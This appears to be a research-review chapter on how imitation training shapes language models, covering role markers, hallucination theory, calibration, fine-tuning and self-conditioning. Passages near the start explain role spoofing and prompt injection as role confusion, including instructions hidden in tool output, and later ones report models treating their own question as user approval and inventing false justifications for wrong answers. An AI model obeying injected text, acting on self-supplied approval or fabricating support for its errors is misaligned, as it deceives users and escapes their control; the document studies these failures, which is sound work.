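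Much of what chat training changes in a model appears at the role markers. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compared the internal features of a base model with those of its chat-tuned version. Of the features found only in the chat model, 40 percent responded mainly to the tokens of the chat template. The study also approximated the chat model's internal activity by using its actual activity at template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. This worked at least as well as adding to the base model's activity the half of the features most specific to chat.

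*The Self-Correction Illusion* tested role tokens more directly by inserting identical text containing a wrong calculation, such as 5 × 16 = 96, under different roles. Changing only the role tokens affected how often models pointed out the error. The effect appeared in several model families, each with its own role markers.

Role markers can affect a model's behavior without reliably separating the roles. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) notes that, in principle, a two-layer transformer could track roles correctly by finding the marker that opens a message and copying the role name after it. But training doesn't have to produce this mechanism, because other cues predict the role just as well in the training data. If users mostly ask questions and assistants mostly answer them, a model can identify the speaker by style. It will be right nearly every time, but it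 can fail when someone writes in an unexpected way.

*The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) found two such shortcuts in models that learned to tell system instructions from user input. The models associated certain kinds of task with a role, and they treated text near the beginning of the input as system instructions. Both shortcuts work on ordinary conversations, where the system message comes first.

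Pretraining makes such shortcuts likely because it trains the model to infer the writer from the prefix. Fine-tuning then adds a role marker that usually matches what the model can already infer.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured what happens when the two disagree. They wrapped each passage of ordinary web text in the markers of five roles in turn (system, user, the model's private reasoning, its reply, and tool output), then trained a linear classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Because the text was the same for every role, the classifier could only learn the effect of the markers.

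Researchers applied a classifier to the internal activity of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, during a short conversation about gardening. With the correct markers, the classifier gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85 percent of being reasoning. Without any markers, the average was 83 percent. With the whole conversation inside the user's markers, it was 85 percent again, and the probability that these passages came from the user was only 2 percent. So the network represented text that sounded like its reasoning in much the same way whether or not the text was marked as reasoning.

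This detailed test covers a single conversation, although Ye and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale with other models. The network could also store the true marker in a form that a linear classifier misses. But the classifier's output predicted how often agents would follow instructions that outsiders had hidden in tool output, so it seems to capture something the models use. This kind of confusion might also explain the cases Dwyer collected, in which Claude took its own question as the user's approval.

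*The Illusion of Role Separation* reports that varying the training examples reduces the model's reliance on shortcuts. It also reports substantial improvements from altering position IDs, the numbers that encode each token's place in the sequence, so that they help distinguish the roles. Every token then carries information about who supplied it, in addition to the marker at the start of the turn.

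## What does the model do when the writer knew more than the page says?

Role markers identify who supplied each token, but not what a writer knew. Someone who writes that a bridge opened in 1874 has usually checked the date in a book or on a plaque, but the sentence contains only the result. Writers constantly use information that the page leaves out, which violates the analogy's third assumption, that they see only the prefix. Cloning would be safe here if that assumption held, but a model that imitates these writers has to produce the date without the source.

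### Guessing the hidden fact

Suppose many people write web pages about their home towns, and many of the pages contain the words "The bridge opened in", followed by a year. Every writer has looked up the year. Nothing earlier on the page shows which town it is, and the opening dates of the bridges are spread evenly over 100 years.

Let h be the hidden fact, here the true year. The probability of a text x is

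P(x) = Σ P(x | h) × P(h), summed over all possible h.

P(h) is 0.01 for every year. A writer who knows the year always writes it, so P(x | h) is 1 if the text gives the true year and 0 if it gives another. The sum therefore gives each of the 100 years a probability of 0.01. As with the line count in the forum post, no model can do better from the prefix alone.

The formula also describes a procedure that draws a year at random from P(h), then writes what a person would write after looking up the date and finding that year. Sampling from a perfect clone gives the same distribution of text as this procedure, so the clone in effect makes up a fact and then writes as confidently as someone who had checked it. It writes a sentence such as "The bridge opened in 1874", and the year is right one time in a hundred.

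Leo Gao made this argument about behavioral cloning in 2021. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) cites him among the sources of a common conjecture that training a model on facts it hasn't learned teaches it to hallucinate, or make up facts that sound plausible.

A developer could in principle prevent the guess by adding everything the writer knew to the prefix, such as the page of the book, but people rely on too much unrecorded knowledge for this to work in practice. If the developer forgets something, the omission is not visible in the output, because the model still writes a fluent sentence with a year in it.

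Even a perfect clone has to guess in this example, since the prefix doesn't identify the bridge. If the page names the bridge, the prefix determines the year, and a perfect clone would write the right one. A real model might still do no better than giving 100 years equal probability, because the date of an obscure bridge may appear only once in its training text, or never. Its guess would look the same to a reader whether or not the page named the bridge.

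### Calibrated probabilities and honest words

A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events they think are 30 percent likely happen about 30 percent of the time. The clone of the bridge writers is calibrated, because it gives each year a probability of 1 percent and each is right 1 percent of the time. But the text it writes is badly overconfident, because it states one sampled year without the 1 percent, which a program could read from the model's output distribution but a reader can't see.

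Log-loss rewards a model for predicting what writers write with calibrated probabilities, even when that means stating things it doesn't know. Suppose 95 percent of writers give the year and the other 5 percent write that nobody knows it. A perfect clone admits doubt only 5 percent of the time, and its expected loss is lower than that of a cautious model that has the same information but admits doubt 95 percent of the time.

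| | Right year | Wrong year | Admits doubt | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect clone | 0.95% | 94.05% | 5% | 4.57 |
| Cautious model | 0.05% | 4.95% | 95% | 7.22 |

Training favors the clone, a model that imitates the writers, by a wide margin, even though nearly everything it writes is false. The clone admits doubt only as often as the writers did, although they had the book and it doesn't.

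*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why log-loss should lead to at least a weak form of calibration. For all the texts that a model rates as more probable than some threshold, δ is the difference between their total probability under the model and their share of the corpus. If δ isn't zero, multiplying all those probabilities by a constant and rescaling would lower the loss, so a model at a minimum of the loss should have a small δ. As evidence, the paper reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, showing that it was well calibrated after pretraining. Later training can undo this because it no longer minimizes log-loss.

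### When the model has learned more than the writer

Suppose a shop trains a model to imitate a worker who knows 90 percent of the prices by heart and looks up the other 10 percent in a database. The model learns to look up the same 10 percent. If it has memorized only 20 percent of the prices, all of them among those the worker knew, it guesses the remaining 70 percent. The model can also know more than the worker. If it has memorized all the prices, it still looks up the same 10 percent.

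Both clones imitate the worker correctly. They look things up when the worker needed to, which is useful only if they lack the same information. Similarly, a clone of a person who is bad at mental arithmetic will use a calculator as often as that person did, however good its own arithmetic is. An unnecessary price lookup does little harm, whereas a wrong price can lose the shop money. But unnecessary lookups can also mislead a developer about how much the model has learned.

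### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his dissertation, and none gave the right title or year.

Their theory predicts how often this should happen after pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. Suppose 20 percent of the birthday statements in a corpus are about people whose birthday it mentions only once. An estimate due to Alan Turing then puts the chance that the next birthday statement is about someone new at about 20 percent too. A model that mentions new people as often as the corpus would has to guess their birthdays, and 364 of every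 365 dates are wrong. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

The guarantee includes a correction for chance that shrinks slowly as the corpus grows. Ignoring any miscalibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18 percent for a corpus with 100 million birthday statements and about 8 percent for one with a million, and there is no guarantee with 10,000. The guarantee also assumes that all the training statements are true and that there is only one way to write each fact. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail.

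The proof uses the model as a classifier, which labels a statement true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The classifier is tested on equal numbers of true statements and random false ones. Ignoring small corrections, the model's error rate when writing is at least twice the classifier's error rate. For birthdays that never appeared in training, the classifier is wrong half the time, so the model is wrong nearly always. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, proved a similar lower bound for a setting without prompts or answers such as "I don't know".

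This proof applies to any method that fits a model to the distribution of text, not only to next-token prediction, so false confidence comes from what the model imitates rather than the order in which it writes. Errors aren't inevitable. A program that looks up questions in a fixed list, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know" never makes anything up, but it imitates the corpus poorly and so has a very large δ.

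The theory also explains why language models rarely misspell words. Spelling follows patterns that recur millions of times, so OpenAI predicts in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), its summary of the paper for general readers, that spelling errors will disappear as models grow but errors about a pet's birthday will not.

Real models may also be poorly calibrated about people they have never encountered. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) trained models on facts about individuals and tested them on new individuals, for whom the best forecast is how common each answer is overall. The models began to hallucinate about the new individuals as soon as they started to learn the facts about those in the training data.

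### Fine-tuning on facts the model hasn't learned

Supervised fine-tuning is a direct test of the conjecture that cloning teaches models to make things up, because the people who write the example answers often know things the model doesn't. Gekhman and colleagues first sorted questions by how reliably a base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, could already answer them. They asked it each question, such as "Where is Paris located?", with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, and for each set they collected the most probable answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was correct, which was the case for 36 percent of the questions, and as highly known if the most probable answer was correct with all ten sets.

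They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts, with the same total number of examples in each, and tested it on new questions. The table shows its accuracy on the questions about highly known facts. An epoch is one pass through the training examples. Early stopping means ending training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaks, which happened after five to ten epochs.

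| Fine-tuning examples | Early stopping | After 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known facts only | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Natural mixture | 98.0% | 95.5% |
| Unknown facts only | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. With early stopping, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing them from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy. Accuracy fell later, as the model fitted the unknown facts. Across all the mixtures, accuracy on the whole test set fell by about 0.8 points for each tenth of the training set made up of unknown facts the model had learned, and rose by about 0.7 points for each tenth made up of known facts it had learned.

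This looks like strong support for the conjecture, but the test questions were about facts the model had known before. Guessing isn't the only possible reason for the errors. The new facts might also have damaged the old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect with other models and tried to separate the two explanations. These are their results for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5:

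| Fine-tuning | New facts learned | Old facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | None in the data | 95.8% |
| Half known, half new | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Half known, half new, changing only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |

(The attention layers are the parts of the network that move information between positions in the text.)

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the kind of new fact affects how much a model forgets, which it shouldn't if the model has learned a general habit of answering without basis. They invented facts about places and gave the places either realistic names, such as "Bergadena", or random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". With realistic names, the model forgot more old facts as the number of new ones grew. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece led to mistakes about real cities such as Milan. With random codes, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million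 new facts. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that most of the damage comes from interference between facts that the network represents in similar ways.

Their remedy fits this explanation. They fine-tuned the model briefly on known facts, kept a copy, and then trained the model on everything, penalizing it for moving its token probabilities away from the copy's. Accuracy on old facts fell about 2 points from its peak, versus about 15 with ordinary fine-tuning, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, the drop was 1.7 points instead of 7.4.

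The result doesn't refute the bridge argument, which is about questions the model could never answer. Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model used to answer the question correctly. Neither experiment measured whether fine-tuning made the model less likely to admit that it didn't know.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

More cloning can teach a model to write "I don't know", but only if developers choose examples that fit what that particular model knows. If a demonstrator admits ignorance about the 5 percent of bridges whose dates are missing from the demonstrator's book, the clone learns to do the same for similar bridges, whether or not it knows their dates. Reinforcement learning can avoid this problem because the reward depends on whether the model's own answer is right, so an answer that is usually wrong can score worse than no answer.

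Whether that happens depends on the scoring. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing is always at least as good as declining. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine score answers this way. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that a guess has a positive expected score only if the model's chance of being right is above t. For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and for t = 0.9 it is 9. The expected score of an answer is then:

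| Chance that the answer is right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the bridge) | 0.01 | −0.98 | −8.90 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

"I don't know" scores 0 in every column, so with no penalty it is never the best choice.

OpenAI published an example of how much models can differ in this respect. It tested two of its reasoning models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

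| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no specific answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

The older o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly, but with a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer model −4. The newer model declined half the questions. When it did answer, it was right 46 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for o4-mini. The comparison doesn't show which change in training made the difference.

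*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested a more direct method, supplementing ordinary reinforcement learning with a separate reward for declining to answer. In experiments that included math problems, moderate values of this reward considerably reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward determined the balance between answering more questions and making fewer mistakes. Training the model beforehand on examples of declining also helped it recognize when to decline, but only when done carefully.

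### When hidden information does no harm

A writer's hidden information causes trouble only in some cases, and *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) works out exactly which ones. Its example is drone recordings of highway traffic, which show the cars' speeds and positions but not the tail lights that drivers use to decide whether to accelerate.

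They reduce the problem to a few yes-or-no variables. A driver sees a signal Z about the positions of the cars and the state L of the tail light, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The driver follows an artificial rule, accelerating if Z and L are equal and not otherwise, and always earns a reward of 1. In the recordings, which leave out L, the driver accelerates half the time whether Z is 0 or 1. A clone that copies these frequencies perfectly therefore accelerates at random and earns 0.5 on average. This is the bridge example with two possible years instead of 100.

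Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim call a demonstrator's performance imitable if the learner can compute from the recordings a policy that is certain to achieve the same distribution of rewards. Formally, P(y | do(π)) = P(y), where y is the reward and do(π) means that the policy π chooses the action instead of the demonstrator. The equation must hold in every world that fits the recordings' causal diagram, whose arrows run from causes to effects.

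They prove that performance is imitable exactly when the learner can see a set of variables that accounts for every link between action and reward other than the action's own effect. The learner can then match the demonstrator's performance by copying the demonstrator's choices given those variables. If the learner sees everything the demonstrator used, this is ordinary behavioral cloning. Hidden information is also harmless if it influences only the action. For example, if the tail light affected the driver's choice but not the reward, the clone's random choices would do just as well.

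The same distinction applies to text. Whether someone writes "big" or "large" may depend on a mood that the page doesn't record, but either word makes a good sentence, so a clone can safely pick one at random. The year on the plaque, however, affects both which year the writer puts down and whether the sentence is true. A writer's performance is therefore imitable on some measures and not others, and a clone can match the bridge writers in fluency but not in accuracy.

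This also limits the earlier result that a clone with the same distribution over texts earns the same average score as its demonstrator. That result covers scores that depend only on the text. The truth of "The bridge opened in 1874" also depends on which bridge the writer meant, and the text doesn't include that.

More information can even make a clone worse. In a simulated highway, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim also recorded when a car on the left braked, which depended on the tail light and the weather. The weather also affected the reward, but not the driver's choices. A clone that used the braking signal changed its speed with the weather. Its distribution of rewards was far from the driver's (a distance of 0.29), while that of a clone that ignored the signal matched almost exactly (0.002).

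### Learning the hidden fact from the history

A learner may gradually infer a hidden fact that stays the same throughout an episode. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated animal to run at a target speed that changed between episodes. The demonstrator saw the target, while the learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. At first the learner can only guess. But if 6 is too fast and 4 is too slow, the target lies in between, and a learner that remembers these signals can soon run at nearly the right speed.

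They prove that a learner can match the demonstrator's average reward in the long run if the history eventually reveals the hidden fact, the learner's policies can use that history, and early mistakes are recoverable. This guarantee holds for methods that train on the learner's own attempts, such as DAgger. For behavioral cloning, the bound adds up all the errors from the beginning of the episode, and in some problems the cloned policy never matches the demonstrator. One reason is that its early guesses become part of the history it relies on. In the running task, giving the cloned policy its last five steps made it worse on average, while DAgger didn't decline sharply.

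The hidden fact also has to persist for earlier context to help much. The tail light of the car in front can change at any moment, so remembering its past states doesn't help much. But which bridge a writer means stays the same for a whole document or conversation. If a user asks when "the bridge" opened, a model could ask which one, and the answer would then stay in the prefix. The web pages provide little training in asking, since the writers already knew which bridge they meant.

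Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, describe the best a learner can do with only recordings, which is to average what the demonstrator would do, weighted by how likely each hidden fact is given the history. Averaging makes sense for steering but not for dates, since the average of 100 possible years is just another guess. The paper adds that some disturbances are hidden from the demonstrator too. In its example, airline staff set ticket prices knowing the season, which the records omit. Fuel and other costs that the staff don't yet know also change the final price, and a naive clone treats these cost-driven changes as the staff's decisions. The paper's method removes this error by relying on older history, which current costs don't affect.

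Recordings can fail completely as training data if the hidden facts are distributed differently in use. Suppose a company's support workers see whether a customer is a private person or a business, but the transcripts leave this out. The worker offers a refund in 70 percent of the transcripts and an exchange in 30 percent. The company then deploys a clone that does see the type of customer. The refunds probably went to whichever type made up 70 percent of the old conversations, but the transcripts can't show which type that was if both react the same way.

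Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues prove in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that in such cases the best and worst policies can look identical in the data. Imitation is still possible if the reward doesn't depend on the hidden fact. Access to the true reward also solves the problem, and the recordings can still speed up learning.

### Predicting can be harder than writing

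Some information isn't stated in the prefix but can be worked out from it. In Yudkowsky's list of products and their prime factors, each product determines its factors, so a model that was better at computing could predict them. But no amount of computation would let a model work out the date of an unnamed bridge, because the prefix doesn't determine it.

Yudkowsky gives a harder example that uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string that looks random. Computing the string is easy, but working back to the text is practically impossible unless there are few texts to try. Suppose a page lists the hashes of random six-digit codes, each followed by its code. A person can write an entry by choosing a code and running a program. A model that can't reverse the function gives every code a probability of one in a million, for a log-loss of 13.8 per code. A model that could hash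 all million codes and find the match would bring the loss to zero. Log-loss therefore rewards an ability that nobody needs to write the page.

He also points out that people spend hours or days on much of what they publish, but a network has to predict each token with a fixed number of layers. In his most extreme example, someone makes up nonsense words, and he imagines a mind that knows the person well enough to give the next word a 20 percent probability. The person didn't need that knowledge to make up the word, because any word would have worked.

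One reply to the post accepts that the prediction task has no ceiling at the human level but rejects much of the reasoning. Its main objection is that people and networks have limited resources and use them where they reduce prediction error most, so what a perfect predictor would need is very weak evidence of what training will produce. Trying to predict lottery numbers, for example, doesn't make someone able to do it. The reply applies the same argument to human mistakes. Some are systematic, and the most efficient way to predict them is often to reproduce the process behind them. Others are random, and predicting them would be like predicting the lottery. If this is right, a network of limited size may be closer to an imitator than Yudkowsky suggests.

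Another commenter illustrated the objection with a version of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the other's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a program that wins a third of its games has learned nothing difficult. The same commenter asked how a model might forecast the outcome of a news story. It could predict the outcome directly, or predict step by step how a person would reason about the story and use the conclusion. In the second case, much of the model's ability would come from copying useful steps that people have written down.

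### Writing out the missing steps

People leave many of their reasoning steps off the page. Someone who writes how many Ds a word contains has counted them silently, and the text gives only the total. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for just the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

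Treating the reasoning as another kind of hidden information gives the same sort of formula as for the bridge:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(z | question) × P(answer | question, z), summed over all possible chains of reasoning z.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 5 percent to the correct product of 17 and 23 when it has to answer at once. If it first writes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 3 = 51, then adds the two, and gets each of the three steps right 98 percent of the time, it reaches 391 with a probability of 94 percent.

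A developer could therefore try to put the missing steps back into the training text by having a model write the reasoning that plausibly led to each statement. But a model that sees the statement can make up reasoning for it, whether or not it is true. For the bridge it might write "The parish records give 1874", and a clone trained on such text would learn to make up the records as well as the date. The developer could instead have the model reason from the question alone and keep the reasoning only if it reaches the right answer. Most attempts at 17 × 23 would pass this check, and about one in a hundred guesses at the bridge's date would pass by luck.

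## Does a model treat its own words as evidence?

After a model guesses the bridge's date, the guess stays in the prefix, where it looks just like a date a writer had looked up. Ortega and colleagues argue that a model that has learned to predict people well will therefore draw false conclusions from its own output, and they call these conclusions auto-suggestive delusions.

### The prize-or-frog problem

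Their example is a game with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. A demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens that box. Recordings show which box the demonstrator opened and what was in it, but not what the demonstrator knew. A model learns these recordings perfectly and then plays the game itself, without knowing where the prize is.

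Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that the player opens. The model's prediction of the demonstrator's choice averages over both arrangements:

P(a = 1) = P(a = 1 | θ = 1) × P(θ = 1) + P(a = 1 | θ = 2) × P(θ = 2) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

Suppose that the demonstrator opens box 1. A spectator can now work out where the prize is with Bayes' rule:

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

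Box 1 has the prize if θ is 1 and the frog if θ is 2, so the probability of a prize is

P(prize | a = 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1.

This calculation is called conditioning, and for a spectator it is correct, because the demonstrator never opens the wrong box.

When the model plays, it samples from P(a) and opens each box half the time. If it conditions on its own choice as it would on the demonstrator's, it predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it picks, but it wins only half of its games.

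The mistake is in the 1 and the 0 that went into Bayes' rule. They are the probabilities that somebody who knew θ would open box 1, whereas the model opens box 1 with probability ½ wherever the prize is. With the right numbers, the calculation becomes

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

The notation do(a) again marks an intervention, meaning that something from outside sets the action, here the model's random draw. The answer would still be ½ if the model opened box 1 in 90 percent of games, because factors that don't depend on θ cancel out.

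Ortega and colleagues' rule is to condition on observations and intervene on one's own actions. The contents of the box are an observation, so they still count as evidence. If the model opens box 1 and finds the frog, the rule implies that the prize is certainly in box 2. Conditioning on the action too gives no answer, because the demonstrator never finds a frog and the formula comes to zero divided by zero.

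The rule also requires knowing what causes what. Suppose a host waits until the player has opened a box, then puts the prize in it. Opening box 1 now makes it the prize box, so a model would be right to predict a prize after its own choice. Recordings of this game would look exactly like those of the first.

Language models face both versions. In the spelling example, a model that happened to write "colour" went on to write "harbour". It was sensible for the model to treat its own word as evidence, because only the text determines which writer it is imitating. But the year the bridge opened was fixed before the model wrote anything, so writing a year gives the model no new evidence about it. The same weights handle both cases, and training with log-loss on human text doesn't teach the model to tell them apart.

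### A reasonable guess and a bad update

The model's first move in the box game is not the problem. Sampling from P(a) amounts to drawing an arrangement at random and doing what a demonstrator would do if it were the true one. The clone did the same when it in effect drew a year for the bridge and wrote it down. Drawing a hypothesis and acting on it is the first step of Thompson sampling, a standard method for making choices under uncertainty. The player draws a hypothesis according to its probability, acts as if it were true, updates the probabilities on the result, and draws again. Ortega and colleagues show that treating past actions as interventions leads to exactly this method.

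They compared the two kinds of update on five slot machines. One machine pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The demonstrator, who knows the best machine, pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The model doesn't know which machine is best, so it starts with 20 percent on each. If it first pulls machine 3, its probability that machine 3 is the best one becomes:

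| Result of the pull | If it conditions on the pull | If it intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Pays out | 82% | 43% |
| Pays nothing | 33% | 8% |

If the model conditions on its own pulls as if the demonstrator had made them, even a losing pull makes machine 3 seem more likely to be the best. The demonstrator is six times as likely to pull a machine if it is the best one, while a loss is only three times as likely on a bad machine as on the best one. Each losing pull therefore doubles the odds that the pulled machine, rather than any given other, is the best, and the model can become more and more certain of a bad choice.

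Ortega and colleagues show three games of twenty pulls for each method. With conditioning, the model pulled the same wrong machine 19 times in one game and won five times. In another game it mostly pulled a different wrong machine, and in the third it found the right one. With intervention, all three games ended well, and the model chose the best machine in 14 of the last 15 pulls.

### Why text makes the rule hard to follow

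To follow the rule, a model has to distinguish the tokens it produced from the rest of the prefix. Ortega and colleagues suggest using two different symbols for each token, one for when the model observes it and one for when the model produces it (the intervened version). Three tokens with two possible values each have 8 possible histories, or 64 if each token can also be either an action or an observation. An ordinary language model's input distinguishes only the 8. All of its pretraining text came from outside the model, so that text contains no examples of the model's own tokens.

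Role tokens don't keep a model from treating its own guesses as evidence. In supervised fine-tuning, a person or a stronger model wrote the assistant's turns, often using information that the conversation doesn't contain. The model therefore learns to treat text after the assistant's marker as well informed, but in use that text consists of its own guesses. A loss mask doesn't help either, since it exists only during training.

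*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to hallucination. When asked about a research paper, a model that is uncertain who wrote it may guess "Maxwell". That guess becomes part of the prefix for the next prediction. In the training text, people who named a paper's author usually had the paper in front of them, so the model continues as if Maxwell were known to be the author.

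Suppose ten authors were equally likely and the model named Maxwell. If it then writes "The title page gives the author as", a good clone will almost certainly add "Maxwell", although the real title page has only a 10 percent chance of containing that name. The second sentence seems to confirm the first, but both depend on the same random draw. If the model instead opened the paper with a tool, the title page would be a real observation and could correct the guess.

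### When conditioning does no harm

If the demonstrator in the box game had told the model where the prize was, conditioning and intervening would give the same answer, because the model's choice could not change a probability that was already 0 or 1. The same is true if the conversation about the paper begins with a copy of its title page. If the demonstrators had no hidden information, their actions would never be evidence of anything beyond the model's input.

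Most real cases lie in between. Suppose a label names the right box 99 percent of the time. After opening that box, a model that conditions on its own choice assigns probability 1 to a prize. The correct probability is 0.99, so the error hardly matters. If the label is right only 60 percent of the time, the model still assigns probability 1, but the correct probability is 0.60. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when observations are informative enough, and the most harm when the context is ambiguous and the model has no way to get more information.

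### Defending an earlier mistake

Several experiments since 2023 have looked for this kind of error in language models. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. A third were about whether a number is prime, another third about whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and the rest about whether a list of flights connected two cities. The researchers chose the questions so that supporting a wrong answer would require a false claim.

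ChatGPT and GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95 percent of the time. ChatGPT answered 40 percent of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 answered 17 percent correctly. After each wrong answer, the models added a justification. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime and claimed that 13 × 745 = 9677, though the product is 9685. When the researchers asked about 13 in a new session, GPT-4 no longer accepted it as a factor. In new sessions, ChatGPT rejected 67 percent of its own false claims, and GPT-4 rejected 87 percent.

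Auto-suggestive delusion would explain this. A person who writes that a number isn't prime has normally found a factor, so the "No" counts as evidence that a factor exists. A simpler explanation is that a "No" calls for a reason, and a model can write something in the form of a reason without becoming more confident that the number has factors. The rejection rates may also be too high, because nearly all the claims in the second test were false, so a model that tended to answer "No" would have done well.

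Many of the errors came from the models answering before they had worked anything out. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step", the models got every senator question right and made errors on at most 10 percent of the prime questions and 30 percent of the flight questions. The missing information was mostly a calculation that the models could do themselves. Yet about 95 percent of the remaining wrong answers contained a claim that the models rejected when asked about it separately.

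### Does seeing its own answer make a model more confident?

A stricter test measures how confident a model is before and after it sees its own words. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) did this with questions such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. The researchers recorded the model's answer and the probability it gave to each option, then asked again. Half the time, the second prompt showed the model's first answer, and otherwise it showed "xx" instead. Some prompts also included invented advice, attributed to another language model, and stated how often that model was right.

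A model draws its first answer from its own probabilities, so seeing that answer again should not change them. In tests without advice, Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, had almost exactly the ideal confidence when its first answer was hidden. When the answer was visible, its confidence was too high by 0.21 on average, and it never changed its answer.

Across all conditions, including those with advice, Gemma changed its answer in 32.5 percent of cases when that answer was hidden and in 13.1 percent when it was visible. Kumaran and colleagues then tested three other explanations.

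Gemma might have just been copying the earlier answer. To check, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even and replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5 percent of the time and its own correct answer 8.8 percent of the time, so its second answer also depended on the question.

Models might also have relied more on text in the prompt than on facts stored in their weights. To test this, the researchers invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the answer and the evidence both appeared there. In the last test, they told the model that its first answer had come from a different language model of similar size.

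| Experiment | Changed its mind, answer hidden | Changed its mind, answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Real cities | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Invented cities, latitudes in the prompt | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer credited to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

The last row complicates the theory of Ortega and colleagues. A model that couldn't tell its own words from other people's would treat the answer as evidence whoever had given it. Gemma did distinguish them, but its own answer made it more confident despite containing no new information, while the same answer from another model had no effect, although it should have counted as some evidence. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to choice-supportive bias, the human tendency to favor an option after choosing it, and suggest a drive for self-consistency. Fine-tuning is another possible explanation, because the assistant's turns in its examples are usually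 right.

When its answer was hidden and the adviser disagreed, Gemma lowered its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule justifies, so the effect isn't general stubbornness. If its initial confidence was below 0.77, it more often than not took the advice of even an adviser that was right only 50 percent of the time, which is chance on a question with two options.

GPT-4o and o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model, also held on to answers they could see. *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025) cites a separate study in which models invented details that favored options they had chosen and interpreted neutral features favorably. Kumaran and colleagues asked only multiple-choice questions, though, so their figures may not hold for longer answers in ordinary conversation.

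### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical mistakes either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. In one example, the user asks for 1 + 1, and either the user's message or the model's reply states that the answer is 3. The model corrects the mistake when it is in the user's message, but ends its turn without comment when the mistake is in its own reply.

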